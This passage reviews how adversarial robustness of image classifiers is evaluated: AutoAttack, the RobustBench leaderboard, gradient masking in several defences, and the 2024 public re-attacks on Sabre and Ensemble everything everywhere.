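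*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents a randomised defence that keeps 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's version for random models and 81.8% under Square Attack, which is gradient-free. Its designers take the lower accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign that the gradients are informative. But gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomised models anyway, as the ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues showed. The designers are also reassured that accuracy kept falling as they raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, accuracy that is still falling means that the attack has not converged. The defence may be sound, but neither result is good evidence that it is.

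Each check compares an attack with other attacks, with a logical limit, or with examples that a tester planted. Passing them all rules out the familiar mistakes behind most of the failed evaluations described so far, but it cannot rule out a weakness that every attack in the comparison misses. Pintor and colleagues make the same point about software, where tests find known kinds of bugs but never show that none are left. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviewed nine sources on robustness testing and found no single procedure that deals with masking in all of fixed models, randomised models, models that take several kinds of input, and AI agents. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that outsiders should keep re-attacking defences even if every designer followed the whole checklist. At the time, about one paper re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

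## The AutoAttack test and the RobustBench leaderboard

In 2020, researchers were testing each new defence with their own choice of attacks and settings, so readers could not compare the results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put about fifty published models through the same test. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy. Several models with better reported results turned out to be less robust than that network, including one whose accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

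AutoAttack became the usual minimum test for a new defence and the basis of RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard for adversarial robustness.

### A test with no settings to choose

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning, because they found that even researchers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' checklist could get the tuning wrong. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and changed both.

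Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its step size automatically so that it explores the allowed region first and then refines the best point it has found. It starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole region, and checks its progress at set times. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, the attack halves its step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it has found no new best point since the last check and did not halve the step size at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far.

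The trouble with cross-entropy shows in its gradient,

∇ₓ L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∇ₓ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the network's score for label i, pᵢ is the probability it gives that label, and y is the true label. Suppose a picture of a dog scores 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "truck", which gives "dog" a probability of 87%. If we multiply all the network's scores by 100, it still chooses the same label for every picture. But the probability of "dog" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the other two to zero. Both parts of the gradient vanish, and PGD stops moving. A network can therefore mask its gradients simply by producing large scores.

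Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy in one of their attacks with the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the dog it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication by 100. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one chosen wrong label at a time.

| Part of AutoAttack | What it does | Fixed setting |
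|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Looks for any wrong label within the budget | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD with DLR | Aims at one wrong label at a time | Nine labels, 100 steps each |
| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label | Nine labels, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, using only the scores | 5,000 queries |

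AutoAttack runs these attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. It uses several because any one of them can fail badly on its own. One network's accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with DLR. The DLR version was the most reliable. It never trailed the best attack by more than 12 points, while each of the others trailed by more than 55 points on at least one network.

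Fixed settings prevent designers from accidentally or deliberately choosing a weak attack, and let other people repeat the test. Four runs with different random seeds on one CIFAR-10 model gave results that typically differed by about 0.02 points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack to measure its models' robustness and attributes the test's popularity partly to its fixed settings and varied attacks.

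For 48 of the 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the designers had run PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with far less computation. A version that averages gradients over 20 random draws also gave a lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised models. AutoAttack was thus a better test than most designers' own tests, which were generally weak. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

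### Entry rules and the two accuracy columns

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. Designers must publish a paper and hand over the trained model, and the organisers run the test themselves. The leaderboard has separate rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

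The organisers exclude three kinds of defence:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round brightness values. Testing them takes BPDA or a similar technique, which a person has to adapt to each model.
- models that make random choices. Averaging over the choices is sometimes not enough to break them, and their answer to the same picture can change from one run to the next, so even the meaning of robust accuracy is less clear.
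- models that run an optimisation while classifying, such as Defense-GAN's search for the nearest generated picture. Computing gradients through the search is very expensive or impossible.

These rules exclude many of the defences that specialists broke between 2018 and 2020. They also exclude diffusion purification with fresh noise, which retains some real robustness, so a defence's absence from the table is not evidence against it. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules could steer researchers away from some ideas, but they preferred trustworthy numbers to a table open to every defence. They promise to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of defence.

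For each model, the leaderboard lists its accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, including attacks by outsiders. The leaderboard ranks models by this second figure. AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, a sign that the model may be masking its gradients.

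### Six years of progress on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 table for L-infinity attacks listed 98 defended models in April 2026, the newest from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted the same 98 in July. These are some of the steps towards the current record.

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
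| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Much larger network, extra pictures | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| The same size of network, 50 million synthetic pictures | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Larger network still, 300 million synthetic pictures | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points, and clean accuracy rose too. Most of the gain came from more data, larger networks and better training recipes. The leading models still use some form of adversarial training, and no entry based on a different principle has outperformed them.

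The figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks also look fairly stable. Many people have attacked the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues, and when Croce and colleagues wrote, the best attack on it beat the second-best by only 0.03 points. Four models at the bottom of the table keep less than 2% accuracy, although their designers had reported 32.32% and 15.5% for two of them.

The two accuracy columns agree for 82 of the 98 models. Eleven models lose at most 0.13 points in the best-known column, each because its own designers ran an additional attack. One more loses 0.37 points. Agreement between the columns is weak evidence, because it can mean either that outsiders attacked a model and failed or that nobody tried.

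### Four entries that lost more

The remaining four models lose more than two points to further attacks, and each contains an unusual component. For three of them, the table also lists the network to which the designers added that component.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
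| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural differential equation, on a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Not listed |

Under AutoAttack alone, the added component appears to improve robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points. After the further attacks, all three networks are more robust without it.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modify a network after adversarial training. They pass the training pictures through it once and record the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the values in each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture). They then add a step before every activation function, which replaces a value a as follows:

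output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a otherwise.

If μ is 2, σ is 1 and α is 0.25, every value between 1.75 and 2.25 becomes 2. The designers argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture, but that an attacker can exploit them.

The output is constant inside that band, so its slope is zero, as with rounding. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the step masks gradients. The step still satisfies the leaderboard's rules, because values outside the band pass through unchanged and the network as a whole has usable gradients. They chose α by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the highest measured robustness without hurting clean accuracy. Hiding more of the gradient can also raise measured robustness, so this procedure may favour values that mask more of the gradient.

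They offered two tests in reply, both on a small network. Square Attack left 60.30% accuracy with the added step and 57.37% without it. But gradient attacks had already cut accuracy to about 50% in both cases, so Square Attack was too weak to reveal what the gradient attacks had missed. Their adaptive attack, PGD with a penalty on changes to values inside the band, left 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the unmodified network. The penalty keeps the attack away from changes that the added step would erase, but it does not supply the missing gradients.

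BPDA does supply them, and it had been available since 2018. Both versions of APGD, combined with BPDA, produced the lower figures in the table. For the record network, the remaining difference of 0.61 points is 61 pictures out of 10,000, and the modified network had faced more attacks than the original. This is too little evidence to show that MeanSparse does harm, but the lower figures remove the evidence that it helps.

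Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, started from a theory of stability. An ordinary network first turns the picture into a list of features, z(0). These then change over a period T according to a learned equation,

dz/dt = f(z),

and the last layer classifies the result, z(T). Training pushes the features towards resting points of this motion, where a small disturbance dies away, like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. In the simplest stable case, dz/dt = −z, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e^(−T), to less than 1% of its size when T is 5.

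The argument concerns small disturbances of the features, but an attacker changes the picture, and the theory doesn't limit how far a small change to the picture moves the features. If they move far enough, they may settle at the resting point of another class. The shrinking also applies to gradients, which could make an attack harder without making the model safer. The best-known figure of 64.20% comes from combining AutoAttack's adversarial examples with others made on the underlying network, without the equation. The model's clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the underlying network's, so the change may have some use, but the table shows no sign of extra robustness.

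The leaderboard's organisers attacked the fourth model, k-winners-take-all, a second time. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced its accuracy to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced another k-winners-take-all network to 0.16%, so even the figures in the best-known column can be far too high.

The warning flag is raised for k-winners-take-all and the differential-equation model. It is not raised for either MeanSparse entry, where the gradient attacks miss adversarial examples but are still stronger than Square Attack. The table lists the flag's status as unknown for 31 older models. The comparison with the unmodified network was more informative than the flag, and anyone who adds a component to an existing model can make the same comparison.

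### The price in clean accuracy

Defence papers usually report the clean accuracy of the defended model, but they seldom report the accuracy of an undefended model on the same images. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 defended models in four of the leaderboard's rankings. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Ranking | All models, against the best ordinary model | All models, against an ordinary network of similar design | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
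|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, matters to someone choosing a model. But it overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Comparing networks of similar design is fairer on that point, though the matches are rough. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published figure for the same design and used one for a related design. The defended network may also have trained on millions more pictures than the ordinary one, which would hide part of the drop in accuracy.

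The 2024 record model's clean accuracy of 93.68% is 1.1 points below that of the undefended network listed at the foot of the leaderboard, but 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary model. It misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered pictures, about 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.50%. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models lose more than 21 points of clean accuracy on average, which would rule them out for most purposes.

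Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model for CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, but that is its accuracy under AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse is second on the leaderboard because of the BPDA result, so the superseded number was still being cited two years after the original claim.

### Attacks of other kinds

Every figure in a ranking applies to one distance and one budget, usually the ones used in training. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included bounded pixel changes, shifts and distortions, and colour changes. Defences had made progress on average over all 180 combinations, but against the worst attack for each model, all 16 did worse than random guessing.

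The worst case over 180 attacks is a severe standard, and the result depends on the strongest settings tested, since a large enough change defeats any model. But a real attacker can choose the type of change, so the average overstates a model's security. Croce and colleagues also warn that a high rank on their leaderboard does not make a model safe to deploy. These limits do not refute the claims in the CIFAR-10 table, which concern only changes of up to 8/255.

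### How far scaling can go

Since size and data explain so much of the progress, more of both might seem to be enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this idea while training the current record model. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic picture sets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted formulas to the results. One of them is

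loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. As N and D grow, the loss approaches E and cannot go lower.

The formulas indicated that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost one percentage point above the old record. Their largest network reached 73.71%.

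The same formulas predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for the record model. An extrapolation across almost nine powers of ten could easily be wrong, and this one assumes today's training methods. It is better evidence that brute force is impractical than that 90% is a true limit.

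Bartoldson and colleagues also looked at why a limit might exist. They asked three members of their own team and the AI model GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best model got wrong. They called a picture valid if two of the four raters named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. The attack had left no recognisable object in some of these. In 39% of the invalid pictures, it had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network.

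If people recognised every attacked picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is striking but rests on three raters who knew the project. By the paper's own figures, the raters must also have misread more than a tenth of the same pictures before any attack, since CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and some are hard to make out, so the agreement doesn't show that the attack caused every human error. The attack was aimed at the network, so the result also doesn't show how people would do against changes designed to fool them.

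Still, the study casts doubt on the assumption behind the whole table that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. If 727 of the 10,000 test pictures no longer fit their labels after the attack, a perfect classifier would score only about 93%. Excluding those pictures raises the record model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Most of its remaining errors are on pictures that people can still recognise.

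### Comparable numbers and a fixed target

Anyone can download AutoAttack and adjust a defence until it scores well. Croce and colleagues foresaw that designers might fit their defences to the test, so they invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The MeanSparse entries show how this can happen without bad faith, when designers choose a setting by its score under gradient attacks. DUCAT, the defence with dummy classes, lost about half of its best AutoAttack score to an attack written for it. A stronger fixed test would help only for a while, because designers could fit their defences to it as well. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that automatically builds sets of attacks from the parts of AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues say they would adopt a better standard test if one appeared.

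The field is still better off with a common test than without one. Before AutoAttack, a defence with 27% robust accuracy could pass for one with 67%, and researchers could not tell which ideas to build on. A fixed test compares similar models well, such as two adversarially trained networks that differ in size or data, because it is likely to miss similar adversarial examples on both. It is much less reliable when one model has a new component, yet readers most want to trust the score when a defence sets a record with such a component. A high AutoAttack score for such a model is a reason to run an adaptive attack.

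Somebody then has to carry out that attack. An earlier site, RobustML, collected defence claims and relied entirely on volunteers to test them, and Croce and colleagues report that too few evaluations came in to keep it up to date. Their own leaderboard guarantees every entry at least one competent attack, and the organisers run further attacks themselves on any model that triggers the warning flag. The MeanSparse entries do not trigger the flag, so the standard test alone gave nobody a reason to try BPDA on them.

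## Public review of single defences

In 2024, specialists attacked two defences by hand and published the results, and the designers of both responded. Sabre's designers changed their code three times, and every version failed. In the dispute over *Ensemble everything everywhere*, one of the defence's designers found a serious mistake the attackers had made.

### Sabre

In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed cleaning each picture before classifying it. Their method filters the picture by frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine detail, and then reconstructs it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the top conferences in computer security, accepted the paper for its May 2024 meeting.

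Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed to two results reported by Diallo and Patras that no sound evaluation could produce. The first was over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. As with the error-correcting scheme of 2019, that budget lets an attacker turn every picture the same flat grey, so the true figure cannot exceed 10%. The second was that accuracy rose from 83% without an attack to 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras attributed the increase to the defence removing noise. Carlini replied that, if so, an "attack" that returned the picture unchanged would be stronger than the one they had used.

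Sabre appeared robust because of an error in its test code. The code applied BPDA to Sabre's cleaning step, replacing a usable gradient with a worse approximation. Dhillon and Carlini had described this risk in 2020. When Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, removed BPDA by changing a single line, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras replied that they had released incomplete code, and published a second version. It contained a step that their paper had not described, which rounds the picture's values to a number of decimal places that depends on the perturbation budget ε:

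decimals = max( min( −⌊log₁₀(1.25 · ε)⌋ − 1, 1 ), 0 ),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. For the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, the formula gives no decimal places, so every value between 0 and 1 becomes either 0 or 1. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are almost pure black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot push them past the halfway point, so the rounding erases most of what an attacker does. Photographs are different. For a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the formula gives one decimal place and levels 25.5/255 apart. If the brightness values are evenly spread, a push of 8/255 then moves about 31% of them to the next level, and the changes add up just as they did in the rounded dog-and-truck classifier.

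Rounding does call for BPDA, but this time the test code left BPDA out. Carlini added it, again in one line, and accuracy fell below the baseline (presumably that of a network with no defence). Diallo and Patras had said that they omitted the rounding from the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that the paper should have described the rounding if the defence needs it to be secure, and that if the defence doesn't need it, adding it cannot be the answer to the first attack.

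The designers then said that the rounding needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. By Carlini's account, he emailed them six times in six weeks to ask for the code or a description, then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, but got neither the code nor a description. He published on 6 May, two weeks before the conference. In late May the designers sent him a third version, with about 300 lines of changes that the paper did not describe either. He disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy fell to 0%.

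A fourth version followed in early June. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an attack on an unnamed defence from that year's S&P, probably this version. The defence had 92% clean accuracy and classified every picture in the test sample correctly under its designers' attack. Following the gradient in one direction made the model more accurate, so Carlini changed one character of the code to follow it in the other direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

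| Version of Sabre | What the designers changed | What Carlini changed in the test | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | – | Removed BPDA from the cleaning step | 0% |
| Second, by late March 2024 | Added rounding | Applied BPDA to the rounding | Below the baseline |
| Third, late May | About 300 lines of code | Disabled one line | 0% |
| Fourth, early June | A further revision | Reversed the direction of the attack (probably this version) | 5% |

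The designers may be right that the first release was not the system they tested for the paper. That would excuse the first failure, but not the MNIST result at a budget of 0.5, which no classifier could achieve. The later versions also failed, each to an attack using only existing techniques.

### How *Ensemble everything everywhere* works

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed the second defence and reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable with the top three models on the RobustBench leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 result was 5 points better than the best model there. With light adversarial training, the reported results rose to about 78% and 51%.

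The defence first makes copies of the picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, scales them back to full size and stacks them, so that the network receives 12 values for each pixel instead of three. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

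It also uses predictions from several layers of the network, not only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the whole network classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers' predictions are still mostly "dog". Their three-step method, CrossMax, is designed to combine the layers' predictions without letting one badly fooled layer dominate.

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer wins by producing very large numbers.
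2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class, so that no class wins because of a single outlier.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the k-th highest score, and output the class with the best result.

Suppose three layers score a picture of a dog, and an attack has fooled the third.

| Layer | Scores for dog, cat and truck | After step 1 | After step 2 |
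|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 1, 0 | 0, −4, −5 | 0, −1, −5 |
| Second | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| Third, fooled | 0, 0, 20 | −20, −20, 0 | −20, −17, 0 |

Averaging the original scores gives 6.7 for "truck" and 3 for "dog", so the one fooled layer makes the answer wrong. After step 2, the medians are 0 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and −4 for "truck", so the highest median gives the correct answer, "dog".

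CrossMax has a second feature that makes it harder both to attack and to test. Each class's final score depends on only a few layers, those with the highest scores and the one with the middle score, and a small change to the picture can change which layers those are. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as a game of cat and mouse for the attacker and counted it as a strength. But k-winners-take-all also relied on sudden switches, which protected it only from attacks that followed the gradient at a single point.

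The designers also proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will be robust. They offered their own results as support: when they changed pictures to raise the score of some class, the changes looked to people like that class instead of like noise.

### The re-attack and its bug

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 22 November 2024) reported that the defence masked its gradients and that an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. The attackers included Carlini and Tramèr, so the team was as experienced as any in the field.

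Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes what happened next. Fort wrote a separate version of the attack that kept track of how much each picture had changed, and could not reproduce the reported results. He then read the attackers' code. Their attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and within a round it correctly kept every value within 8/255 of where the round had started. But each new round started from the previous round's output and measured its budget from there, instead of from the original picture. The limit on the total change after n rounds was therefore

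n × 8/255.

Fort measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. One of the attackers' pictures had changed by 83/255, more than ten times the stated budget of 8/255. The limit on the total change passed half the brightness range by the sixteenth round, enough to turn any picture grey, and reached 160/255 after 20 rounds. The near-zero accuracy was therefore not evidence against a claim about changes of 8/255.

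Zhang confirmed the bug by email on 10 December, 18 days after the re-attack appeared, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later. When the team corrected the attack and reran it, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The corrected paper thanks Fort and describes saving the altered images to disk so that a separate program can check how far they are from the originals.

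Fort maintains that the defence has real robustness. The attackers had tested a demonstration version from a public notebook, and when he attacked a stronger version, which combined 54 layers, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. His complaint about the choice of target is fair, and his figure is well above the 1% expected from guessing. But it is a preliminary result from the designer's own attack, so the true figure could be lower. Even the reported figure is less than half of the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan had claimed, and less than half of what the best adversarially trained model kept at the time.

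He also questions whether some of the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed two pictures that had fooled the model within the correct budget, a house that it labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong labels. Two selected pictures cannot show how common such cases are. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, leaving out such pictures raised the best model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than six points, while the corrected re-attack lowered this defence's accuracy by 51 points.

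The results also count against the designers' hypothesis. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues remark that the changes' meaningful appearance was perhaps more convincing than the accuracy figures. A model can evidently have gradients that make sense to people and still misclassify most pictures under a competent attack.

### What reviewers can see

Reviewers could have caught Sabre's impossible results without running anything, since both were in the paper's figures. The same conference had accepted a similar paper the year before. Carlini describes a plot in that paper where an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2.5 succeeds only about 30% of the time. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 is already enough to turn any picture into any other. Another figure in that paper reports that the defence resists an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of the picture, where almost every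 MNIST digit lies.

He compares this with a paper that claims to have settled whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Even a reviewer who knew nothing of the subject would be suspicious and ask for an expert. He thinks reviewers of adversarial-example defences don't do this because they don't realise how hard the problem is. He has some sympathy for them, as they are volunteers who often receive a pile of papers just after finishing their own. But checking accuracy at a budget of 0.5 takes a minute, and a conference could require the result in every defence paper.

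The bug in the attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* would have been much harder for a reviewer to notice. A bug that weakens an attack can produce impossible results, such as accuracy that rises under attack. A bug that lets the attack exceed its budget produces very low accuracy, which readers expect of a new defence after so many failures. To catch it, someone has to measure the altered images, which reviewers rarely have. A few printed examples would have helped here, because a change of 83/255 is plainly visible.

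Both disputes therefore depended on access to code, as neither Carlini nor Fort would have made much progress with the papers alone. Carlini could print each of his first two attacks on Sabre as a one-line change that any reader with the designers' code could try. Fort confirmed his suspicion by reading the attackers' program. But releasing code does not establish which version a claim refers to, so Sabre's designers could answer each attack by saying that the attacked version was not the final one.

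### Comments and corrections

Several machine-learning conferences handle their submissions on the website OpenReview, and some of them let anyone read the reviews and add a comment. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues cite a comment there by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein about *Ensemble everything everywhere*, so at least two outside teams examined that paper. A comment takes less work than a paper, and reviewers see it next to the submission before they decide. However, someone who finds the submitted paper elsewhere will not see the comment.

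The published versions of papers seldom change after an attack. In December 2025, a year after the re-attack, the NeurIPS conference's page for *Ensemble everything everywhere* still gave the original 72% and 48% and did not mention the re-attack. In November 2025, the computer-science bibliography dblp listed Diallo and Patras's paper without a correction or retraction, though a bibliography can miss a notice on the publisher's site. A reader who looks up either defence by its title can easily miss the attack on it. RobustBench does better, with a column for the best known attack, but it covers only models that meet its entry rules.

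*Position* (2025) proposes that machine-learning conferences set up a track for refutations and critiques of earlier papers. It argues that when a prestigious venue accepts a flawed paper, other researchers waste time building on it, attention moves away from more careful work, and authors learn that exaggeration is rewarded. Sabre illustrates the last point, since its designers have a paper at a top conference, while the attack that refuted it appeared as a preprint and a blog post. The proposed track would give attackers a publication for their work and put refutations where the conference's readers look. It would not by itself add a note to the original paper. Reviewers would also have to check the refutations, and reviewers of the first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* would have had little reason to doubt it.

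### Standing challenges

An older way to invite attacks is to publish a model and ask everyone to break it. The MNIST challenge of 2017 had several rules that would have prevented the problems of 2024. Madry and colleagues kept the weights secret at first but published a hash of the model file, a short code computed from its contents. Anyone could recompute the hash after the weights were released, so the organisers could not have quietly replaced the model. Attackers submitted a file of 10,000 altered test images rather than a program, and the organisers' script checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3 before it measured accuracy. A similar check would have rejected the oversized changes in the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

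The group ran a second challenge in the same form for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255. *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) attracted far less interest, at least at first. All four black-box attacks on its list were the organisers' own, and the best of them left 63.39% accuracy. The organisers released the weights in December 2017, and their white-box PGD attack then left 47.04%. By August 2018, one outsider, Tianhang Zheng, had reduced this to 44.71%. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of the group's CIFAR-10 network to 44.04%, so the 2018 result was close to the best anyone has achieved.

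| Challenge | Best attack with secret weights | Best attack with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limit 0.3 | 92.76% | 88.00% (August 2021) |
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 63.39% | 44.71% (August 2018) |

The secret phase thus overstated robustness by almost 19 points on CIFAR-10. The public phase worked well on MNIST, where nine people submitted twelve white-box attacks over more than three years before the organisers closed the challenge in May 2022. Both challenges tested adversarially trained networks that the organisers had built themselves and whose gradients worked normally. Researchers learned a great deal about those two networks, but the challenges did not test the defences that other people were publishing at the time.

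Two contests in 2018 accepted public submissions of defences as well as attacks. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues describe one at NeurIPS in which some participants submitted models and others attacked them. Attackers saw only each model's final label. This restriction is realistic for an online service, but it means that surviving the competition is not evidence of white-box robustness.

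The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest had no perturbation budget. Attackers would be free to submit any picture that several people unanimously agreed showed a bird or unanimously agreed showed a bicycle, and a defence would have to avoid confident mistakes on all of them. This removed the objection that small bounded changes don't match real threats. The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks, to make sure that the task was possible. In this warm-up, the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* tested defences on 1,000 pictures with small changes to every pixel, 1,000 that the organisers had moved or rotated, and 100 with a small total change under the L2 distance. Researchers submitted defences to the warm-up, but the main contest appears never to have produced a result. Its rules also required people to judge every submitted picture, which makes such a contest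 slow and expensive to run.

### For and against attacking in public

Speed is the best argument for public re-attack. The audience at S&P could know before Sabre's presentation that the defence did not work, whereas a formal correction might have taken months, if it came at all. The exchange over *Ensemble everything everywhere* was faster still, because the two sides checked each other. The faulty attack on stochastic activation pruning had stood for more than two years, but Fort, who had the code, the skill and a strong reason to look, needed less than three weeks to check the attack on his defence. Security researchers can also show that a defence fails by publishing an attack that others can run, which Carlini considers an advantage over most fields, where critics can only complain about a bad result and hope that someone listens.

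However, the process depends on very few people. Carlini took part in both re-attacks of 2024, and by then had broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. When the same few specialists judge most defences, their habits and mistakes affect the whole record, and many papers are never re-examined. Many more people seem to have the skill to do this work. Carlini estimates that hundreds or thousands could, and in the slides for a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he complained that undergraduates were breaking published defences. In a talk on the lessons of the field, he says he can tell within two days whether a defence for images works.

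Researchers have little reason to spend those two days. An attack on an obscure defence interests few readers, and one that uses a known technique is hard to publish as new research. The attacker can also lose goodwill, and several colleagues whom Carlini respects tried to talk him out of publishing his post on Sabre. He ended the post with a standing offer to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next adversarial-example defence at one of the four leading security conferences before he does. He left out machine-learning conferences because they accept too many such papers. If AI agents can carry out routine attacks, the work will take less effort, but somebody will still have to check the attacks and persuade the conference to act on them.

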